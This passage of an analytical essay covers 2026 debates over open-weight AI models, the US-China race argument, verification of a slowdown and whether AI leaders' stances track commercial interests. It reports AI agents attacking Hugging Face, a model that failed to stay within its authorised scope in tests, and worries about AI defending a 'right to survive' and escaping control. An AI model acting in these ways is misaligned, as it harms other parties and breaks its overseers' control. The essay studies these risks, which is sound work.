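The claim is even weaker for biology. Amodei argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because there's little money in it. He would control dangerous materials, speed up approval of treatments, and change course if harmful cases appeared. Controls on materials make sense whatever happens to open models. But the historical record comes from a time when few people had the skills, and Amodei worries that AI will spread them.

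The pre-release testing Amodei proposes could settle some of these questions for individual models. For an open model, testers would have to remove the safeguards first, since an attacker could do the same. They would also have to guess what later modifications might add. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, which may make open models safer. If a developer could confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model and leave that part out of the published version, an attacker would have less to unlock.

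### Whether American open models displace Chinese ones

There is little evidence that American open models are taking users from Chinese ones. In July 2026, Constellation Research's *Anthropic* described many American open models as trying to catch up. In November, Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO* reported that Chinese models had gained business users in America because they were often cheaper and did comparably well on many tasks. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is more than ninety times the size of Muse Glimmer, so the two hardly compete. The open version of Muse Spark is a more plausible rival, but it came out only in October.

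Two Republican House committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, evidently didn't expect competition alone to be enough. In November they urged the administration to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open models and to give American developers of open models more computing power. The administration was also considering whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

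It's also unclear how much influence displacement would bring. Washington could use ZTE's dependence on American chips against it because Washington could stop the supply, but nobody can stop the supply of a model that people have already downloaded. An American company that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't have to send data to Moonshot, and Beijing can't switch the model off. The remaining, subtler influence comes from what the developer trained the model to say or avoid, which matters because Chinese models have to pass political tests at home, and from users' habit of waiting for the next version.

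Open weights help Chinese developers reach more users despite the chip shortage. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions within days of launching K3 because demand nearly exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights are public, data centres anywhere can run the model on their own chips. Chip controls can therefore limit which models China trains without doing much to limit their spread.

Beijing is competing for the same users. A week before Huang's post, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and offered 5,000 training places to developing countries, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*. A developing country choosing between free models may care more about such help and price than about which government calls itself open.

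### Whether restriction protects the largest laboratories

Opponents of restriction suspect that safety rules for open models would mainly protect companies that sell closed ones. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three biggest names missing from the original letter, would gain most from a crackdown. Amodei concedes that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says that has never been his goal. Ball's objection to K3, that open models reduce the commercial return on frontier ones, also supports the suspicion.

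Anthropic was hardly in trouble without such protection. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported in late July that business customers were still paying its premium prices. But K3 had been released only two weeks earlier, and a company can want protection from a rival before it starts losing customers.

The suspicion is well founded for a ban, but less clearly so for testing. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, so the cost would fall on companies that can afford to train a frontier model. Start-ups could still suffer if they lost access to the strong open models they build on. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from getting advanced capabilities.

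A fair safety test might in practice ban open models. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards and anyone can remove them from the open version, the closed version could pass while the open one failed. Testers would then be right to treat the two differently, even though companies selling closed models would profit. Whether this happens depends on how dangerous the models are and whether methods such as modular training work, which we can't determine from a company's motives.

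In the summer of 2026 the administration took the opposite approach, telling leading developers that it wouldn't put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to Head Topics. The outlet also reported that Trump and Vice-President JD Vance backed Huang's return to Nvidia partly because they saw him as a protector of such models. The exemption spares open developers a burden that closed ones carry, although nobody can withdraw an open model after release if it has a problem that a test would have found.

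## Whether the United States can slow down if China does not

A slower pace might make AI safer and still be a bad choice for the United States, if China used the time to take the lead. This is the core of the race argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China is close behind the United States in AI.
2. China will not slow down, whatever the United States does.
3. The country that leads when AI becomes powerful enough will gain lasting power over the others.
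4. Therefore any limit on American developers is dangerous.

The third premise makes this more than an ordinary worry about competition. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) calls the prize a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. People who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to bring such an advantage think it would speed up all research, including research on weapons and on AI itself, until nobody else could catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the result as a change in international relations "from anarchy to hierarchy".

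### Who uses the race argument

Andreessen made a simple version of the argument in 2023, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. That year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount.

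Officials and companies then used the argument against regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance said too many rules could "kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and spies. A month later OpenAI told the White House that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects these and similar statements.

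Amodei accepts much of the argument. Anthropic has written that Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" and that a shortage of compute holds them back. The Indian Express reported that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. But he rejects the conclusion, because he thinks the United States can slow down somewhat and still keep its lead.

### Objections to the premises

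Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant, for the sake of argument, that AGI is coming soon and will bring a decisive advantage. They still think racing is a mistake for the likely winner, because it makes several kinds of disaster more probable, including loss of control and preventive war. A country that expects its rival to gain an unbeatable advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. This danger exists even if engineers can control AI, and it grows as both governments become more convinced of the third premise.

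They also object to treating China's behaviour as fixed. If the United States races, it gives China a reason to race too, while an offer of cooperation might give China a reason not to. Racing might make sense if China were certain to race whatever the United States did. They doubt that the two countries are racing to AGI yet.

The third premise may also be false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises Washington for assuming that whoever gets to AGI first wins. A country with nuclear weapons could deter a rival with better AI, at least until that AI could find and disable the weapons. If coming second is safe, the United States has less reason to take risks to be first.

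Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that dropping safety rules makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, the rules slow developers substantially, and the extra speed makes the country safer. Against the first condition, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A lead that disappears so quickly is a poor reason to give up safeguards, but the United States could also easily lose it by slowing down.

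On the second assumption, Abiri compares AI rules with environmental standards for cars, which he credits with creating Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD. The comparison is weak because a safety test doesn't obviously create customers, as those standards did for cleaner cars. A stronger argument is that most proposed rules would take little time. A two-week test would use up two weeks of a lead that Epoch AI put at seven months on average, and a duty to report incidents would take almost no time. People who make the race argument treat both like a year-long halt.

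### A game with two countries

A simple game with invented numbers shows how much the choice between pacing and racing depends on the size of the risk. Suppose the United States and China start level, and each must either pace or race. If there is no catastrophe, being ahead is worth 1 to a country, a tie 0.7 and second place 0.3. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both. A country that races while the other paces takes the lead. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if both pace and 40% if both race.

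The remaining number is the chance of catastrophe when only one country races. The table shows what each choice is worth to the United States if that chance is 20% and if it is 35%. China faces the same choices.

| Risk if one side races alone | China's choice | Value of pacing | Value of racing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Paces | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 | 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 | Race |
| 20% | Races | 0.80 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Race |
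| 35% | Paces | 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 | 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 | Pace |
| 35% | Races | 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195 | 0.60 × 0.7 = 0.42 | Race |

At 20%, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 0.42, although both would have got 0.665 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. LawAI, a research institute, compares countries at rough parity to two runners on the starting line who would both be better off canceling the race. But at 20%, each runner would be tempted to run even after agreeing to cancel.

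At 35% that temptation disappears. If China paces, the United States does slightly better by pacing too, so neither side gains by racing alone. The change happens at 33.5%, where racing alone is worth exactly as much as pacing together. Mutual racing also remains stable, because a country that paces while the other races does worst of all. Since pacing together is only slightly better than racing alone, the United States would have to be about 94% sure that China would pace before pacing became the better choice.

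Two Americans who agree about China's intentions can still disagree about what to do if one of them thinks AI is more dangerous. Someone who shares Huang's view that the risk is zero should want to race even if China paces. China's estimate of the risk matters just as much. If Washington thinks the solo risk is 35% and Beijing thinks it is 20%, Beijing will race, and Washington's best response is to race too.

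The result also depends on the value of winning. If a safe lead were worth 0.8 instead of 1, racing alone at 20% risk would be worth only 0.64, and mutual pacing would be stable even at that risk. The race argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise.

The example simplifies an older line of research. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes their model, each competitor has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins. Cutting safety therefore improves a competitor's chance of winning, but it also pushes rivals to cut theirs.

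More recent models differ on whether fear can stop a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states choose between racing and pausing, and a moratorium serves both under some conditions. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is. The invented game can produce that result too, because fear favours restraint only if restraint makes disaster less likely. If a country's own choice doesn't change the chance of disaster, the risk reduces the value of pacing and racing by the same proportion, and racing remains the better choice.

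### Whether America's lead lets it slow down alone

The game assumes that the two countries start level, which favours the race argument. If the United States instead had a large enough lead to stay ahead even if it paced and China raced, it should pace whatever China did. With the 20% figure, pacing would be worth 0.95 if China paced and 0.80 if it raced, while racing would be worth 0.80 and 0.60 respectively. *America First* similarly argues that the need to coordinate with China rests on the idea that China might otherwise overtake the United States, and that if only the United States can build a frontier model, it might be able to pace alone.

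The American lead is probably too short to provide all the time Amodei wants. He wrote in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If Chinese models are about seven months behind and keep improving at the same speed, an American delay of a year would put China ahead by about five months.

There are two ways around this. Chip controls might lengthen the lead. Chinese developers might also slow down when American ones do, because they partly copy American models and can't distil a model that doesn't exist yet. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which accepts a lag in models for about ten years while the country catches up in chips, and concentrates on applying AI in industry. But Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own methods, so an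 American slowdown would probably slow China less than it slowed the United States.

### The July letter and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, which they said the world lacks, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Experts told Nolan that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to less careful rivals, which is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries, so the companies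 wanted someone neutral to check that all of them were slowing down.

Amodei asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that he was asking now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had not wanted a slowdown earlier because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Amodei now considers models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. This answers a common argument for racing, that safety researchers need more advanced models to study. His answer is less convincing if future models will fail in ways that current ones don't.

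His plan has three steps, and he doesn't insist on taking them strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access that employees have, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and the White House accord later that month backed similar measures.
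- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rivals can agree among themselves.
- **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them.

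Amodei proposed several levels of agreement with China. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. The next would require tests before release, perhaps through an international standards body. A harder one would set a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The hardest would be a full pause. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

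In November Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not get there first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove his worry about China. He gives two other reasons, AI's benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, but doesn't say whether they would be enough for him to oppose it.

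### How the other leaders and Trump replied

Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. ABC News reported that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption. Hassabis also expressed support.

Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding abilities is a much weaker form of pacing than slowing research. An unreleased model can still help build its successor, and it can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Withholding would also do little to reassure a rival government, which could hardly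 tell whether a country was hiding its best models or hadn't built them.

Microsoft's Nadella and Suleyman differed slightly. Nadella backed evaluators and "deliberate pacing", but warned against leaving oversight to a few companies. Suleyman was wary of "imposing things on everybody else" and preferred enforceable standards, containment and independent testing. Zuckerberg, who opposed an industry-wide slowdown, said Meta hadn't demanded that rivals follow when it delayed Muse, The Indian Express reported. Huang said America could lead safely.

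Trump rejected the idea. "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress," he told Huang's audience by phone (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He suggested that slowing American AI would help China, saying, "Whoever wins AI wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said of a possible Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that statements like these put the value of winning at its maximum, which leaves the least room for agreement. Trump also puts the risk near zero, calling the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. For someone with both beliefs, racing is the right choice whatever China does, so Amodei can't change Trump's mind by showing that China might cooperate.

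### What Chinese officials and scientists say about the danger

The Chinese government also rejected the call for a slowdown. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering" would hamper sound global governance of AI. The Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American hegemony, according to Alberto. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the technological balance of power, and that he doesn't need American permission to speed up or slow down.

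This only partly supports the second premise. Amodei asked China to accept a speed limit while the United States kept it short of chips, so Beijing had reasons to refuse unrelated to its view of the danger. Nobody knows how Beijing would respond to an American offer that limited both countries equally, because Trump hasn't made one. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on technology policy at the firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wants a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models, though the two sides haven't agreed on which models to test or how.

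Beijing has made its own proposals for controlling AI. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it proposed testing AI systems according to their risk, supported talks on an international institution within the United Nations, and called for all countries to have access to the technology. Under official Chinese guidance from 2024, companies should be careful with models that can deceive people or copy or modify themselves. These examples come from *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024).

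Several prominent Chinese scientists have gone further:

- Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu who now directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, compared AI to nuclear technology. He said that, given the choice, humanity might have done better not to discover uranium.
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned that a superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants.
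- Fang Binxing, a cybersecurity expert, wrote in 2020 that AI systems defending a "right to survive" could bring disaster for humanity.

Zhang and Zeng also signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023, as Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did. In 2024 Zhang joined Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI and several Western scientists in warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

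These statements show that some people in China also fear losing control of AI. They don't show how common the fear is there, because Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks and stopped in mid-2024. Most of the people they quote are academics, and the heads of companies may think differently. If Eric Xu of Huawei is right that a lack of compute keeps Chinese developers from seeing the dangers, they may become more worried only as they catch up.

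The two governments may also mean different things by safety. The Chinese standards body that warned about self-copying models also lists content that "violates core Socialist values" among the main risks. An agreement to test models would have to specify which dangers it covered, or American developers could end up helping enforce Chinese censorship.

### What the talks in 2026 produced

Trump and Xi refused to slow down but agreed to talk. After they met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House didn't explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

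On 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Later that month, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced this on 20 November and said that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that he also said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. The agreement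 goes further than one from November 2024, in which Xi and President Biden said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But the word "major" excludes many operations, and Bessent didn't describe any way to check compliance.

None of this slows AI development. The Shenzhen agreement is close to the easiest of Amodei's levels because it rules out one dangerous use, and exchanging test methods is a small step towards the next level. The incident channel may matter more than it appears to. The New Indian Express draws a lesson from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which includes a situation where the leading country pauses while the one behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, rather than when it gets fewer chips. Detailed reports of what went wrong at OpenAI might do more to change Beijing's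 estimate of the risk than an essay by an American chief executive.

### What verification a slowdown would need

The two governments would need something that inspectors can measure. The test ban treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where the parties couldn't reliably detect them. Later treaties capped missiles that satellites could count. A speed limit on self-improving AI is harder to check because, as The New Indian Express puts it, a data centre training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes.

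Limiting compute is a partial solution, since a frontier model needs tens of thousands of chips in buildings that use a great deal of power. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know roughly how many advanced chips each country has and where they are. They would also need records showing whether those chips were training a model or running one. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad through shell companies would make the first requirement harder to meet. Any limit would also become less effective as training methods improved, because a limit that allowed a safe amount of progress one year would allow more the next.

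Inspectors would therefore also need access to the people and the code. American companies find this difficult even with evaluators they trust. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that the laboratories haven't given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" promised, partly because they have secrets to protect. A Chinese laboratory would have much more reason to keep out inspectors sent by Washington. Anthropic, which won't sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies, would be very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors this access. Inspectors from neutral countries might be more acceptable, but they would need enough expertise to recognise a hidden training run.

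The inspections wouldn't have to be perfect. In the invented game with a 20% solo risk, a country that secretly races expects 0.80. Suppose its rival sometimes catches it early enough to draw level, after which both race and get 0.42. Cheating then isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught that early exceeds about 36%. Inspections that missed more than half of all violations could therefore still deter cheating, provided they caught the rest before the cheating country had built a decisive lead.

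Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they reveal. In a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the danger rises as competitors learn more about one another's capabilities, because those who know the race is close have more reason to cut corners. It would help if inspectors could confirm that each country was keeping to the limit without disclosing exactly how far along its AI development was.

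## Whether the leaders' positions follow their commercial interests

Many of the leaders' positions on chips, open models and pacing would also make money for their companies. Critics suspect that the money explains the positions. Their suspicion has three parts:

- Chip sellers oppose export controls because the controls cost them sales.
- Laboratories that buy chips favour the controls because they hurt Chinese rivals and, during a shortage, leave more chips for American buyers.
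- Laboratories warn of danger because the warnings make their products sound powerful, which attracts investors, and because frightened governments may pass rules that only large companies can afford to meet.

The claim that leaders' positions follow their commercial interests is a claim about cause. Nvidia would clearly earn more if it could sell freely to China, and some suspect that Huang would say something else if Nvidia made its money another way.

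### Regulatory capture

The worry behind the third claim is regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a policy that goes against the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that companies lobbied for isn't capture if it serves the public interest, nor is a harmful law that the industry didn't influence.

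In the best-known version of regulatory capture, which goes back to the economist George Stigler in 1971, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, to keep newcomers out. Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, and most worried that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and one of them, an economist at a think tank, said such barriers don't matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

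Suppose a compulsory safety test costs $20 million. That would add only 2% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run, so it would hardly stop a company that can afford one, but it would ruin a start-up that spends $5 million on a small model for hospitals. Whether testing protects the largest laboratories from competition therefore depends mainly on which models it covers, and Amodei says he would exempt the less capable ones.

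Lawmakers may find it hard to draw that line. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know little about a technology seek advice from people who know more, and in AI those people often work for the companies concerned.

Opponents of regulation also try to influence policy. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news articles and counted 249 instances of methods that can lead to capture. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The race argument also appeals to the national interest. The count suggests that critics who look for capture only among people asking for rules will miss much of it, though it doesn't measure how often companies succeeded.

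### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), explained how moral and commercial groups can support the same rule. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the same laws because their legal competitors have to close. The law may disappoint the Baptists, since people can still buy alcohol from bootleggers on Sundays.

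The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and large AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from the bans. It says such alliances needn't be cynical, because people in an industry may share the advocates' concerns, but that the costs of regulation still fall hardest on smaller firms. It also thinks competition gives the large companies a motive to seek protection, because the price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023.

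In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle later applied the theory to Altman's 2023 licensing proposal. He thought one man could play both parts. Altman's moral appeal might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but licensing could also let OpenAI help set the standards for everyone else.

Companies can gain from a rule simply because they already follow it. Yandle's oldest example is the weavers of thirteenth-century London, who obtained a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth to have the dimensions used in London. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large AI companies may likewise want the law to require their existing practices, so that only their competitors have to spend more. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, so a law requiring such evaluators would demand less of these two companies than of one that had made no preparations.

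The theory also fits chip controls. China hawks and people worried about AI safety make the moral case for them, while American laboratories gain if their Chinese rivals have fewer chips. In the dispute over open models, universities and small companies want free access to AI, and Nvidia sells the chips used to run it.

### Nvidia's charge against Anthropic

Nvidia has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. After Amodei defended regulation on a podcast in July 2025, an Nvidia spokesperson told Fortune that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source will only stifle innovation" and make AI less safe and less democratic. Anthropic answered that it stood by its support for export controls. Lichtenberg (2025) reported the exchange in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. Anthropic had also told Fortune that Amodei never claimed only Anthropic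 could build safe AI, and that he wanted a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. Amodei called the idea that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie".

A rule that binds Anthropic can still cost its rivals more, so the fact that it binds Anthropic is a weak defence against the charge of self-interest. The better defence is that a developer that has already tested its model can meet a transparency standard cheaply by publishing the results. A developer that hasn't tested its model has no excuse except the cost of testing.

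Nvidia had its own interest in the accusation because more open models mean more customers for its chips. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, and their examples include Andreessen and his firm.

### What the Associated Press found

In September 2026 the Associated Press investigated what Anthropic and OpenAI stood to gain from their warnings. Its report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, noted that both companies needed new capital before going public and that midterm elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies seemed to be trying to win public favour and set the terms of their own oversight.

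Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment research firm PitchBook, said the companies were "creating a wall or a moat" around themselves. In his view, a lab that looks like the safest bet attracts investors and computing deals with suppliers such as Nvidia and Google, and smaller competitors then struggle to grow. This could happen without any new law, so Trump's opposition to regulation wouldn't prevent it. But warnings could also put investors off, since a company that wants the whole industry to slow down is asking for its own product to improve more slowly.

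Conrad Stosz used to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency that tests models that companies submit voluntarily. He said the companies were promising to set their own audit rules and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from the agency. An evaluator who depends on a company for access and future work has a reason to be lenient. Stosz now works for Transluce, an evaluation lab that has worked with both companies, and he asked whether embedded evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent.

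Amodei had called for mandatory testing in June, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules. But companies risk little by asking for a law while the president opposes it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI rules in public support them much less in private.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that talk of existential risk distracts from present dangers, such as the military's use of AI to kill people. Critics were making this complaint before the 2026 warnings. *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* (Arnold and Toner, 2024) describes critics who call extinction fears a "sleight-of-hand trick" by technology companies. Arnold and Toner think people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction could support many of the same measures, including independent audits, a public record of AI incidents and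 clear liability. If a company talks about extinction but resists these measures, the charge of distraction becomes more plausible.

Anthropic's spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, and Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Neither answer rules out a commercial motive, but they suggest two tests: whether a belief came before the interest it serves, and whether acting on it costs money. A third is whether companies with the same interest hold the same view.

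### Whether the belief came before the interest

The timing of Altman's call for regulation is fairly favorable to him. In early 2015, he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in very young companies. His post *Machine intelligence, part 2* asked the American government and all others to regulate superhuman machine intelligence, though he thought it was probably still decades away. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) covered the post on 6 March. Altman and Musk didn't introduce OpenAI, as its co-chairs, until that December, according to Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). Altman therefore didn't invent the danger to sell ChatGPT, which came out more than seven years after his post.

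The post does hint at his later commercial interest. Altman wrote that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and by the end of the year he was running a laboratory that aimed to be one of the good guys. His early writing also doesn't explain why he warns more at some times than others. He opposed government approval of new models in 2025, when OpenAI was growing quickly, and began supporting pacing in 2026. His fear is probably real, but commercial interests may still affect when he expresses it.

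The same test is of little use for chips. Anthropic was already competing with Chinese developers when Amodei wrote about DeepSeek in January 2025. Nvidia was selling to China before the United States restricted AI chip exports in 2022, so Huang's interest came before his campaign against the controls.

Amodei has described a personal motive that predates Anthropic. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei's father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years. Amodei says this taught him how urgent progress is. If so, he has both a personal and a commercial reason to want AI quickly, and his call for pacing goes against both. But the evidence for this motive is his own account, which he gave while defending himself against the label "doomer".

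### Whether the position costs money

On the same podcast, Amodei asked for "more people willing to go against their interest". Anthropic went against its own interest when it barred Chinese-controlled companies and lost their business. But the ban also makes it harder for Chinese developers to distil Claude into a cheap copy that could take Anthropic's customers in other markets. The ban therefore costs Anthropic less than the lost sales, though nobody outside the company can say how much less.

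OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue when it paused training. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes put safety ahead of a launch. It is weaker evidence that Altman fears extinction. Even Huang thinks nobody should ship an unsafe product, and a company with no fear of extinction might also hold back a model that could break into its customers' computers and lead to lawsuits.

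Huang's position on China could make Nvidia money, but not much while chips are scarce and other customers are waiting to buy them. If he cared only about next quarter's revenue, he would have little reason to keep arguing with Washington.

He may sincerely believe that the controls will strengthen Huawei and weaken American influence. He may also be thinking of a time when chips are plentiful and Nvidia has to compete with Huawei for customers. These motives are hard to separate because a stronger Huawei would be bad for both Nvidia and the United States.

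### Whether companies with the same interest agree

Mark Zuckerberg has played down the danger of AI for a decade and opposes an industry-wide slowdown, although Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, builds large models and buys enormous numbers of chips. If warning about AI were simply good business for an AI company, he would have reason to do it too.

This counts somewhat against the suspicion, but Meta's interests aren't really the same. It earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less on persuading people to pay for its models. Some of its models are open, and they might fail a safety test that closed ones passed. Its recent models have also been weaker than the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A slowdown helps the leading companies stay ahead, so a company that is behind has reason to oppose one even if its chief executive is worried.

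OpenAI and Anthropic are a closer match, since they sell similar products to many of the same customers. Yet in 2025 they disagreed about regulation. Altman told senators that prior approval would be disastrous, while Anthropic supported state disclosure laws. Similar commercial interests evidently did not lead them to the same position. By September 2026 both wanted pacing. OpenAI's agents had by then attacked Hugging Face, and both companies were looking for investors, so either fear or the need for investment could explain why Altman moved closer to Amodei.

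The leaders' positions fit their commercial interests better on export controls. Zuckerberg disagrees with Amodei about extinction, open models and pacing, but both want to keep advanced chips from China, and OpenAI asked for the same in 2025. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all need chips and compete with Chinese models. Huang, whose company sells the chips, opposes the restrictions. Their views on national security could also explain this division.

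### Why the tests can mislead

A company that gives up revenue can gain a reputation worth more than the revenue it lost. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which may trust a supplier more after seeing it turn money away. If Rolfes is right, investors and chip suppliers also reward that reputation. A sacrifice is better evidence of sincerity if the company makes it quietly or keeps making it after the praise has stopped.

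Commercial interests can also have an influence when people sincerely believe what they say. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support academics who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. Investors and boards can choose chief executives in the same way, so a leader may have sincerely held a belief for years but have the job partly because that belief suits the business.

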